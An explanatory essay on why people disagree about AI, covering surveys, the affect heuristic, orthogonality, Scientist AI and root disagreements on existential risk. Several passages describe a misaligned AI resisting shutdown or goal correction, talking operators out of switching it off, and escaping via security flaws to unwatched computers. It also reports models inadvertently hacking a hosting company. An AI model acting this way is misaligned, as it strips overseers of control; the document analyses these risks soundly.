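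The panel rated the size of the change on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24 percent for level 9 and 11 percent for level 10, which adds up to a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did. The superforecasters' total was about 66 percent, and the public expected less.

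A high level on this scale could be wonderful or terrible. Extinction would surely belong at level 10, and so would an end to ageing and poverty. Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares would all choose high numbers, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, would choose a lower one. So the loudest optimists and pessimists agree that AI's effects will be very large, and the sceptics expect smaller ones.

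The panel also judged whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. Among the experts, 57.5 percent thought a somewhat or very positive effect was most likely, compared with 69.8 percent of the superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public. The question was limited to one country and two decades and did not cover the likelihood of a catastrophe, so an expert who expected a positive effect might still have been very worried about extinction.

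The experts expressed mixed feelings when asked more specific questions. Of those surveyed, 72.7 percent said AI will make people better at solving problems, and 68.4 percent said it will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41 percent of them must have made both predictions, because the two shares add up to 141 percent. These predictions are modest compared with the end of disease or human extinction, but they show that people who consider one effect at a time often predict both gains and losses.

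The wider American public also seems torn. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a September poll, describes people as optimistic about scientific advances from AI and worried about jobs. Pessimism outweighed optimism. Most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

### Questions that make people pick a side

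Polls can easily miss mixed beliefs. Suppose a computer scientist thinks AI has a 65 percent chance of leading to a good outcome and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction. If a pollster asks whether she is optimistic or pessimistic, she will say optimistic, and her answer won't show that she sees a risk of extinction. If the pollster instead asks whether an AI catastrophe is plausible, she will say yes, but that answer won't show that she thinks a good outcome is much more likely.

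Grace and colleagues mention two earlier surveys that worked this way. In 2023 the Generation Lab, a polling firm, asked 216 computer science professors where "we will land with AI in the end". Seventy-two percent expressed some degree of optimism, and 17 percent were pessimistic. In 2022 another team asked 327 computational linguistics researchers whether decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent agreed. A journalist could accurately report from the first survey that experts are hopeful and from the second that many are alarmed, and readers might well imagine two hostile camps.

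People's forecasts are also a poor guide to how fast they want AI to advance. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of these, 39 percent chose faster progress, 35 percent slower progress, and 27 percent the current speed. Since 68 percent of the whole sample expected more good than bad, many optimists must not have wanted faster progress. Opinion may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work.

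Researchers may misjudge one another, or at least the public. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much other people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet most researchers in the survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. They may have thought that the public worries about the wrong risks, but researchers who blame other people's fears on ignorance make their own fears harder to notice.

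### The affect heuristic

Psychologists found a deeper reason for the apparent conflict long before the debate about chatbots. The riskier people think something is, the less beneficial they tend to think it is. They rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very useful, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as the reverse.

This is odd, because risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together across the things people use. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) explain why in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. An activity with large benefits may be safe or dangerous, but society usually bans activities that are dangerous and useless, so few things with high risk and low benefit remain in use.

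In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic looked for the source of the pattern. According to Finucane and colleagues, a group that included both Alhakami and Slovic, the study found that the link between the two judgments depended on how a person felt about an activity in general. People who liked it thought its risks were low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it thought the reverse. Finucane and colleagues later used the term "affect heuristic" for this shortcut of judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling instead of working them out separately. "Affect" here means a feeling that something is good or bad.

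The 1994 study did not rule out another explanation. When asked about risk, people might have thought carefully about the benefits too, subtracted them, and reported a net figure. If they also subtracted the risks when asked about benefits, the two ratings would be inversely related even if feelings played no part.

Finucane and colleagues tested the two explanations by putting some people under time pressure. Careful subtraction takes time, so a deadline should weaken the link between risk and benefit ratings if the link depends on subtraction, and strengthen it if the link comes from quick feelings. They asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Half the students had as long as they liked, and the other half had about five seconds for each rating,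 with a clock counting down.

The link became stronger under time pressure. A correlation of −1 means two ratings move in perfect opposition, and 0 means they have no linear relation. When Finucane and colleagues compared different students' ratings of the same item, the average correlation was −0.12 without a deadline and −0.37 with one. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. They also calculated a correlation for each student across the items, and the average went from −0.33 to −0.45. That last difference was borderline statistically significant, and the groups were small, with 26 and 28 students. The experiment is evidence against careful subtraction, but it would be weak support for a theory on its own.

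A second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short paragraph about each, and rated them again. One group read only that the risks were high, another that the risks were low, a third that the benefits were high, and the fourth that the benefits were low. (The four groups add up to 219 students, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 213.) Someone who judged risks and benefits separately would have no reason to change their rating of the one the paragraph did not mention.

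Many students also changed their rating of whichever one, risk or benefit, the paragraph they read did not discuss. For example, one paragraph described nuclear power's good safety record and close regulation but did not mention the benefits of the electricity. On a ten-point scale, the average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across the twelve combinations of technology and paragraph, changes in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75.

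The effect was a tendency, and many individuals did not show it. The paragraphs moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

### What happened in the replication

Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the paragraph experiment with the original texts and a far larger sample. They wrote down their analysis plan in advance and recruited people online in the United States and Britain, of whom 1,552 remained after exclusions. They did not repeat the clock experiment.

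Three of the four kinds of paragraph worked as predicted.

| What participants read | Predicted effect | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit seems lower | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit seems higher | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk seems lower | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk seems higher | −0.14 |

The last prediction failed. Participants who read that a technology had few benefits came to think it less useful, but not more dangerous. The predicted effect had also been missing from the original results for nuclear power and food preservatives. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news about risk stirs feelings more than news about usefulness does. Or people may know that useless things are seldom very dangerous, since nobody would put up with something that was both.

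They are also cautious about the role of feeling, because neither experiment with the paragraphs measured whether a change in participants' feelings about a technology caused the change in the other rating. The cause might be less emotional. Some people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and so answer the same question twice. The distinction hardly matters for the argument about AI, because either way, telling people about a technology's dangers tends to make them rate its benefits lower, and telling them about its benefits tends to make them rate its dangers lower.

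If people judge AI as they judge nuclear power and natural gas, a talk about extinction will make some listeners doubt that AI could cure cancer, even if the speaker never mentions medicine, and a talk about cures will make some less afraid of losing control of it. The audience would then think the speakers contradicted each other, although they discussed different questions. This may be one reason people think Yudkowsky and Soares oppose technology, despite their high hopes for it.

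### Ratings of AI by experts and the public

The same inverse pattern appears when people rate AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues recruited 1,100 people to represent the population of Germany. They wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", and each participant rated a random 15 of them for personal risk, usefulness and other qualities. The correlation between risk and benefit was −0.524 across the 71 statements and −0.639 across participants, based on each person's average ratings.

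The figure for statements is less surprising than it looks because many of the statements describe outcomes that are plainly good or plainly bad. Participants rated "AI is misused by criminals" as the riskiest, and people don't need a mental shortcut to see that AI-assisted crime is dangerous and has little benefit. A few statements broke the pattern. For example, participants thought that AI making valuable art would be fairly safe but useless.

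The figure for people is more relevant here because it shows that those who saw more danger in AI's future also saw less use in it. Chance may explain some of this, since each person got a random selection of topics. A person who drew surveillance and warfare would report more risk and less benefit than a person who drew health care.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the same statements to 119 academics who work on AI and compared their answers with those of the German public. The experts saw less risk and more benefit overall. Perceived risk and benefit were also much more weakly correlated among the experts (−0.295) than among the public (−0.639), and the margins of error do not overlap. Each expert also received a random selection of 15 statements, so chance differences in which statements people received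 are unlikely to explain the gap.

Perhaps people who know a subject well form separate opinions about its parts, while others rely on a general impression. That would fit the timed experiment, in which students with less time to think relied on a single judgment. However, the experts were a convenience sample, recruited through the researchers' own networks, lists of recent authors and referrals. Most were German, and eleven reported only basic knowledge of AI. They were also younger and more often male than the public sample, so expertise may not explain the difference. The 71 statements included "AI will destroy humanity", which the public thought more likely than the experts did. But the correlations cover developments ranging from humorous machines to machines that decide about death, and the link might be stronger or weaker for catastrophe alone.

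The affect heuristic does not fit the positions of well-known writers well. If people judged AI only by whether they liked it, most would think it either beneficial and safe or dangerous and useless. Andreessen holds the first view, but the best-known people who warn of catastrophe do not hold the second. The heuristic seems to explain how audiences hear the argument better than it explains what the main participants believe.

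### When hope and fear should move in opposite directions

People's hopes and fears about AI can be inversely related without anyone reasoning badly. In the worked example above, a lower chance of controlling AI made a great outcome less likely and a catastrophe more likely. Two people who disagreed only about control would therefore disagree about both outcomes, in opposite directions, even if neither had any feelings about AI. A survey of many such people would show a strong negative correlation between their estimates of the two outcomes.

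The experiments with the paragraphs are better evidence of a bad habit than any survey, because people in them changed one judgment in response to information about another. But we cannot infer from students' and online volunteers' ratings of natural gas whether Andreessen underestimates the danger of AI or Yudkowsky exaggerates it. An estimate that began as a feeling may turn out to be right, and the psychology of the people arguing about how AI systems acquire their goals does not determine whether their arguments are sound.

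The habit is easier to notice in oneself. Amodei's list of cures assumes that the AI system is aligned, so it contains no evidence that alignment will succeed. Someone who feels less worried about losing control after reading it has probably let their judgment of the benefits influence their judgment of the risk. Someone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares and then doubts that a well-controlled system could cure cancer has probably done the reverse.

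## Can the benefits be had without the danger?

A system that could find a cure for Alzheimer's disease would have to read widely, form hypotheses, plan experiments over months or years and notice its own mistakes. A misaligned system trying to escape human control would need much the same abilities. If so, evidence that AI will bring great benefits is also evidence that it could be dangerous. Some people conclude the opposite, that a machine clever enough to cure diseases would understand what people want and do it. Others hope to build systems that have the useful abilities without whatever makes them dangerous.

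### The same abilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) discusses the skills that would make an uncontrolled AI system dangerous, including persuasion, programming and long-term planning. These skills also have uses that almost everyone would welcome.

| Ability | In medical research | In a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Organising years of clinical trials | Behaving well until nobody can stop it |
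| Programming | Analysing millions of genomes | Breaking into other computers |
| Persuasion | Recruiting volunteers for a trial | Talking its operators out of switching it off |
| Designing molecules | New drugs | New poisons |

A system's independence matters as much as its skill. Amodei expects AI to produce cures by working autonomously, in millions of copies, with access to laboratories, and these same conditions would make it harder to supervise.

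In the worked example above, the 66.5 percent chance of a great outcome and the 15 percent chance of catastrophe both assume that somebody builds advanced AI. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, both figures halve, to about 33 and 7.5 percent. Evidence that machines are becoming more capable therefore raises both figures, while evidence about whether they can be controlled raises one and lowers the other. An optimist who expects a century of medical progress in a decade cannot dismiss the danger by saying that machines will never be capable of much. Andreessen instead dismisses it by denying that machines could have goals of their own.

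### Would a clever enough system do what people want?

A system clever enough to cure cancer would know that nobody wants it to "get rid of cancer" by killing all the patients, as people sometimes imagine a machine doing. This is a good argument against the risk of simple misunderstanding, and today's chatbots already interpret most requests sensibly. But a system could know what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do and use that understanding to cheat her.

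Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general form of this answer the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could in principle combine nearly any level of intelligence with nearly any final goal (one it pursues for its own sake). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Intelligence and goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that, if they were the two axes of a graph, almost every point would represent a possible agent.

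Searching for a good plan works much the same way whatever the plan is for. If a programmer reversed one sign in a strong chess program, it would look just as many moves ahead for ways to lose. Similarly, a superintelligence might devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

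One objection is that a highly intelligent machine might discover moral truths and feel moved to act on them. The philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that a machine might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

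The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for inferring from it the much stronger claim that hostile AI is likely. The criticism is fair, because developers do not pick goals at random from all the possible ones. They train systems to be helpful, and only evidence about real systems can settle how well that works. The thesis also implies that a superintelligence that cares about people is possible, which optimists need to be true.

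Bostrom's second idea, instrumental convergence, does more to make the danger plausible. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A system whose only goal is to cure cancer has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because it would cure less cancer in either case. A goal as good as any on Amodei's list could therefore lead a system to resist people who wanted to correct it.

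### Müller and Cannon's objection

Two philosophers, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, think the usual argument for existential risk uses the orthogonality thesis illegitimately. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

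They accept both claims, but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. A machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes stepping back from a task and asking whether it is worth doing. The claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Because the senses differ, the two claims can both be true without supporting a conclusion together.

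Müller and Cannon use a program that plays Go to examine whether one meaning of "intelligence" could serve for both premises. An ordinary Go program has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system able to think that far beyond the board would never realise that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. A foot soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while a general keeps reconsidering which battles are worth fighting. A machine that thinks like the foot soldier doesn't seem superintelligent, but if it thinks like the general, it could question its own goals.

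The best answer comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), who agrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could ask whether its goal was a good one. But it would have only its current goal to judge by. Suppose a system that wants as many paperclips as possible wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and in most situations it will keep its present goal. It could make an exception if, for example, a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and promised 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The system would then agree to change because that would lead to more paperclips.

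Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from coming to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and, because it is intelligent, would conclude that it is not. If "better" means only "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping promises is not better, other things being equal, and the Go machine would be right to reject the claim that it is. Müller and Cannon need a meaning of "better" that does not depend on the machine's goal.

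Häggström concedes that this could happen if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them will act on them. He is sceptical, but admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that machines can have the stable goals these claims would rule out.

Giving the three claims some chance of being true lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe but doesn't eliminate it. If someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that all three are true, and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if they aren't, their overall estimate of the risk should be 8 percent. This assumes that true morality protects people, which it might not. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace humans with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

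Häggström's answer seems right for an agent with one clear goal. Real systems may be messier because, as Amodei observes, they pick up many humanlike motives. An agent with competing motives could revise one of them in light of the others, as people do. But this wouldn't necessarily make it kind. People who have thought hard about their goals have joined terrorist cells as well as monasteries. Even Müller and Cannon think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

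### Narrow tools

Intelligence alone does not ensure good behaviour, so some researchers want to build intelligent systems that lack another property the danger requires. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous loss of control requires three properties together: intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning; affordances, the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. If they are right, removing any one of these would prevent most such disasters.

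The most familiar method is to restrict a system's intelligence to one field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists, and it has no information about politics, passwords or its own off switch. Even agents can be narrow. A self-driving car tries to reach a destination but can only steer, accelerate and brake. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such systems safely, though they warn that several narrow systems could collude.

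Narrow tools are limited because many great discoveries connect things that specialists had kept apart. A program that only predicts protein shapes would not have revealed that part of a bacterium's immune system could edit human genes. Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow tools with help from a more general system, so that the tools inherit some of its wider understanding, but somebody would first have to build the general system safely.

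### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose building that general system without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have extensive knowledge of the world but would only explain observations and estimate probabilities. Its world model would generate theories about what causes what, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

The system would average over all plausible theories instead of choosing one. Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new drug equally well, but one gives it a 40 percent chance of causing liver failure and the other gives it none. If the theories started out equally probable, the Scientist AI would answer 20 percent. A system that chose the second theory would put the risk at zero. Simpler theories start with more weight. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times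 less probable. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories that contain hidden instructions for pursuing a goal, because the instructions would make the theory longer.

For research, the system would suggest the experiments likely to be most useful for ruling out wrong theories. People would run them and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it could not store a plan there.

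Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Either kind of training could give a system goals that nobody intended. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Scientist AI would avoid both. Software would label most text as a particular person's statement, so that the system would try to explain the statement instead of copying it. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happened after people heard it. Otherwise, the system might learn to make its predictions come true, for example by forecasting a bank run and thereby starting one.

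Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. To illustrate with simplified numbers, suppose a predictor could cause a disaster only by understating the danger in 20 separate answers, and each answer independently had a one in ten chance of containing that error. The chance of all 20 errors would be 10⁻²⁰. But that chance might be vastly higher if a single hidden cause could produce all of them at once. Rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers could supply such a cause, so it is very important that training never does this.

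Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but have not yet supplied a complete algorithm for it, and their proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A person or a short program could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the action, report the result and ask again. The 2025 paper recommends using a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which would estimate the harm from each answer and block the risky ones, but someone who controlled the software could remove the guardrail.

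### Two cases of misuse

A system with no goals of its own can still help someone with bad goals. Two events in late 2026 show how hard it is to separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. Both events concern misuse and provide no evidence about misalignment.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much of this cryptography relies on mathematical problems that people believed nobody could solve in a reasonable time, so a model that improves at mathematics may also improve at breaking codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an example from that summer, in which researchers used a general-purpose model to find a much better attack on HAWK, a new digital signature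 scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

The two companies say the December weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newest American standards, which use different mathematics. They are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. The discovery gives defenders time to act, but the same knowledge would help a thief. Nobody could have trained a model to find such weaknesses for defenders without also making it useful to attackers.

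The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. After the release, anyone could download the model and Moonshot could no longer control its use. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company left material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

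One test cannot show how much damage a model would do, and stricter filtering might have achieved more. But the small fall makes sense, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug that crashes a program can often find one that lets an attacker in, so removing this skill would leave a company with a model that is worse at programming to sell.

Companies can also separate benefit from danger by limiting who has access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model only to trusted testers at first. This reserves the benefit for defenders only until a rival releases a comparable model to everyone. Limiting access also doesn't prevent accidents. In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,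 according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The statement acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Its supporters therefore want many of the benefits that optimists promise, but oppose pursuing them through superintelligence until those conditions are met.

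The statement would restrict AI by its level of ability, while the Scientist AI proposal would restrict it by whether it has goals. A Scientist AI with more knowledge than any human expert might fall under the ban even though it had no goals, at least until its designers had convinced other scientists and the public. A system might also become dangerous through a few skills long before it surpassed people at nearly everything, and so before the ban applied. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, for example, didn't have to be superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues expect risks to rise steadily as particular abilities improve, perhaps with no clear moment at which AGI arrives.

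### Which benefits would survive?

Most of the benefits that come from knowledge would remain if people switched to tools or a Scientist AI. Doctors could still get better diagnoses, chemists promising molecules, and governments honest forecasts. People would lose benefits that depend on a machine doing the work, such as household robots, software that runs a business, or laboratories that operate overnight without staff.

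In medicine, the main loss from doing without agents would be time. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 50 spent thinking, 30 spent on laboratory work and 20 spent waiting for cells to grow. If a Scientist AI made the thinking ten times faster, the project would take 5 + 30 + 20 = 55 weeks. If agents also made the laboratory work ten times faster, it would take 5 + 3 + 20 = 28 weeks. Agents would nearly double the speed, but even without them the project would take little more than half the original time. The gap would grow if agents could run thousands of projects at once, because without them the number of laboratory workers would limit how many projects could run. If the project were developing a cancer drug, people would die during the delay, though the drug would still become available.

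Bengio and colleagues accept that one benefit, defense against a hostile superintelligent agent, may someday require a safe superintelligent agent. They hope a Scientist AI could help people find out whether such a safe agent is possible. They would not trust an agent with that research, because it might propose designs with flaws that served its own goals.

### Would competition favour agents?

A drug company that finishes in 28 weeks will probably beat one that finishes in 55, even if both would have found the same drug. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of competition between companies and between countries to favor systems that act on their own. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, which would justify far more investment than companies have made so far. They think only global coordination can solve the problem, but they hope coordination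 would become easier if people could get many of the benefits safely.

Science is already moving towards agents. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, has begun experimenting with AI in science. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, run the experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a project from the first idea to a finished paper by itself, which is nearly the opposite of Bengio's design despite the similar name. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading AI conference.

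Competition can favor safer products. A hospital might pay more for an agent with a reliable guardrail, and an insurer might insist on one. But Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A customer would then have to pay for two very capable systems to get the work of one, and a firm in a hurry may decide to go without the guardrail.

LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, is now working on ways to extend the Scientist AI from a predictor into an agent, according to its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The predictor would still have no goals, and separate code that people could inspect would take the actions. LawZero's mathematical argument covers the predictor but not the larger system, so most of the benefits that require a machine to act still depend on whether people can control an agent.

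## Is the dispute about values, or about whether AI can be controlled?

People may disagree about AI because they have different values or because they expect different outcomes. If one person would give up a cure for cancer to protect people who might live in a thousand years, and another would not, no experiment on AI will resolve their disagreement. An experiment might help if they disagree about whether people can keep a very capable system under control. The public argument about catastrophe seems to be mainly about expectations, especially about control.

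### How to take an argument apart

The most detailed evidence comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The guests include leading AI researchers, company heads and critics, and the interviews often last two or three hours.

Language models did most of the reading, summarising each guest's views on AI and then breaking the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. The study distinguishes five kinds of premise.

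| Kind of premise | What it states | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a word or category covers | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual safety machine |
| Current fact | What is or has been the case | New technologies have always led to countermeasures |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Cause | What leads to what | If some AI systems go rogue, good ones can stop them |
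| Value | What is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with machines |

Speakers rarely state every premise their arguments need. Yampolskiy, for example, argued that permanent safety would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. His argument also depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever written such software. The models supplied missing premises like this one on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent. About three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one such premise.

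The models then sorted the conclusions by topic and attitude. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, and Koçak and colleagues removed 40 in which one person had drawn both conclusions. For each of the remaining 9,182 pairs, the models checked whether a single speaker could hold both conclusions and, if not, which premises clashed. They then identified the root disagreements, which are the clashes that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

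### LeCun and Yampolskiy

LeCun argues that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks of AI and can manage them by developing it gradually. Engineers made jet engines safer by improving their designs over decades, he says, without ever discovering a general theory of jet engine safety. He expects AI developers to start with a system as smart as a cat and add safeguards as they build smarter ones.

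Yampolskiy concludes that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run, and compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. No proof about the system's behaviour would stay valid, because the system would keep learning and rewriting itself, and could store parts of its code somewhere its makers never looked.

The models found seven clashes between the two men, of which three were roots:

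- **Forecast:** will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- **Cause:** if some AI systems go rogue, can well-behaved ones undo the damage?
- **Current fact:** does the long record of successful countermeasures tell us anything about a disaster that nobody survives?

The other four disagreements, including the one over the jet engine and perpetual motion machine analogies, would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about how gradually AI will improve. The questions about rogue systems and countermeasures are also nearly the same, since in both LeCun's claim conflicts with Yampolskiy's point that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance.

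The conclusions are less opposed than they sound. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but airlines manage the risk well enough for most people to fly. LeCun could similarly accept that nobody can guarantee AI will always be safe and still think the danger is small. But he cannot accept that a first serious failure is likely to happen and to be final. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so a moral argument against it would not change either one's mind.

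Not every pair fits this pattern. Andreessen argues that stories of AI catastrophe are untestable, and that they contradict themselves because the machine in them is brilliant enough to destroy the world but easily derailed by a bug. Yudkowsky describes a specific sequence in which a system finds a security flaw, moves to computers that nobody watches closely and improves itself there. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence. The five kinds of premise don't include a separate one for such disputes, a limitation that Koçak and colleagues acknowledge.

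### What the disagreements are about

Across all the pairs on existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts.

| Kind of disagreement | Share of roots | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The last column adjusts for how often guests talk about each kind of premise. Nearly 39 percent of the premises in these arguments stated current facts, so the same share of disagreements would be about current facts if disagreements fell on premises at random. The actual share was half that. Forecasts accounted for more than twice the share of disagreements expected at random, and values accounted for less than expected. All the differences except the one for definitions are too large to be easily explained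 by chance.

Koçak and colleagues also had the models list the causal stories on each side, then grouped these stories by hand under five questions. Counting the arguments that rely on the stories shows roughly what the two sides argue about.

| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Can people shape an AI system's motives and keep control of it? | 29 | 35 |
| How quickly could AI become powerful enough to be decisive? | 21 | 35 |
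| Would AI protect humanity or replace it? | 20 | 16 |
| Is it too soon for precautions, or already late? | 19 | 13 |
| Does the danger come from AI itself or from people who misuse it? | 12 | 16 |

The most common subject of the arguments was control, followed by speed, and together they account for more than half. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10 guests, is that nobody can see a path from current AI to superintelligence any time soon. Five guests argued, as Andreessen does, that AI will not want to dominate anyone because it did not evolve.

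A few guests did disagree with the pessimists about values. In four of the optimistic arguments, machines carry life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans die out. One guest thought that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the machines might go on to do something interesting. These people could agree with Yampolskiy about every forecast and still deny that the result would be a catastrophe. They are a small minority, but evidence about whether AI can be controlled would not settle their disagreement with him.

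### Why 82 percent of the pairs conflict

The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82 percent) as conclusions that one person could not hold together. This result looks surprising if claims about benefit and claims about catastrophe are usually compatible.

However, the study did not pair claims about benefits with claims about catastrophe. Every conclusion in these pairs is about existential risk, and most of the optimistic ones are that the risk is low, distant or manageable. Scientific discovery and medical progress formed a separate topic with only 13 conclusions, which the study did not pair with anything. The two conclusions in a typical pair on existential risk therefore contradict each other about how dangerous AI is, but they may be fully compatible on its benefits.

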